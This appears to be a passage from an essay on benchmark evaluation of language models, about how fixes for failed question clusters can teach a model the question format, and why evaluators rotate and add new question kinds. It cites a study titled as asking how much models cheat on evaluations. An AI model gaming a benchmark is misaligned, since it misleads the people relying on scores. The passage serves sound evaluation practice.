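A developer can help keep a model from learning the format by varying everything in the training questions that the description leaves open, including the number of lookups. Outsiders can't tell from the benchmark score whether this worked, so a developer who claims to have fixed a failure should publish the model's results on questions in the unfamiliar format, or let someone else write those questions.

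Once a developer has targeted a cluster of failed questions, even with an honest repair, the cluster is no longer a reliable measure, so someone has to keep replacing the questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a private test that its creators rebuild from six months of new research papers in eight fields. New questions of the same kinds would still miss the eight weaknesses that the benchmark in the opening example never covered. To find those, an evaluator has to add kinds of question that no developer has yet had a reason to target.
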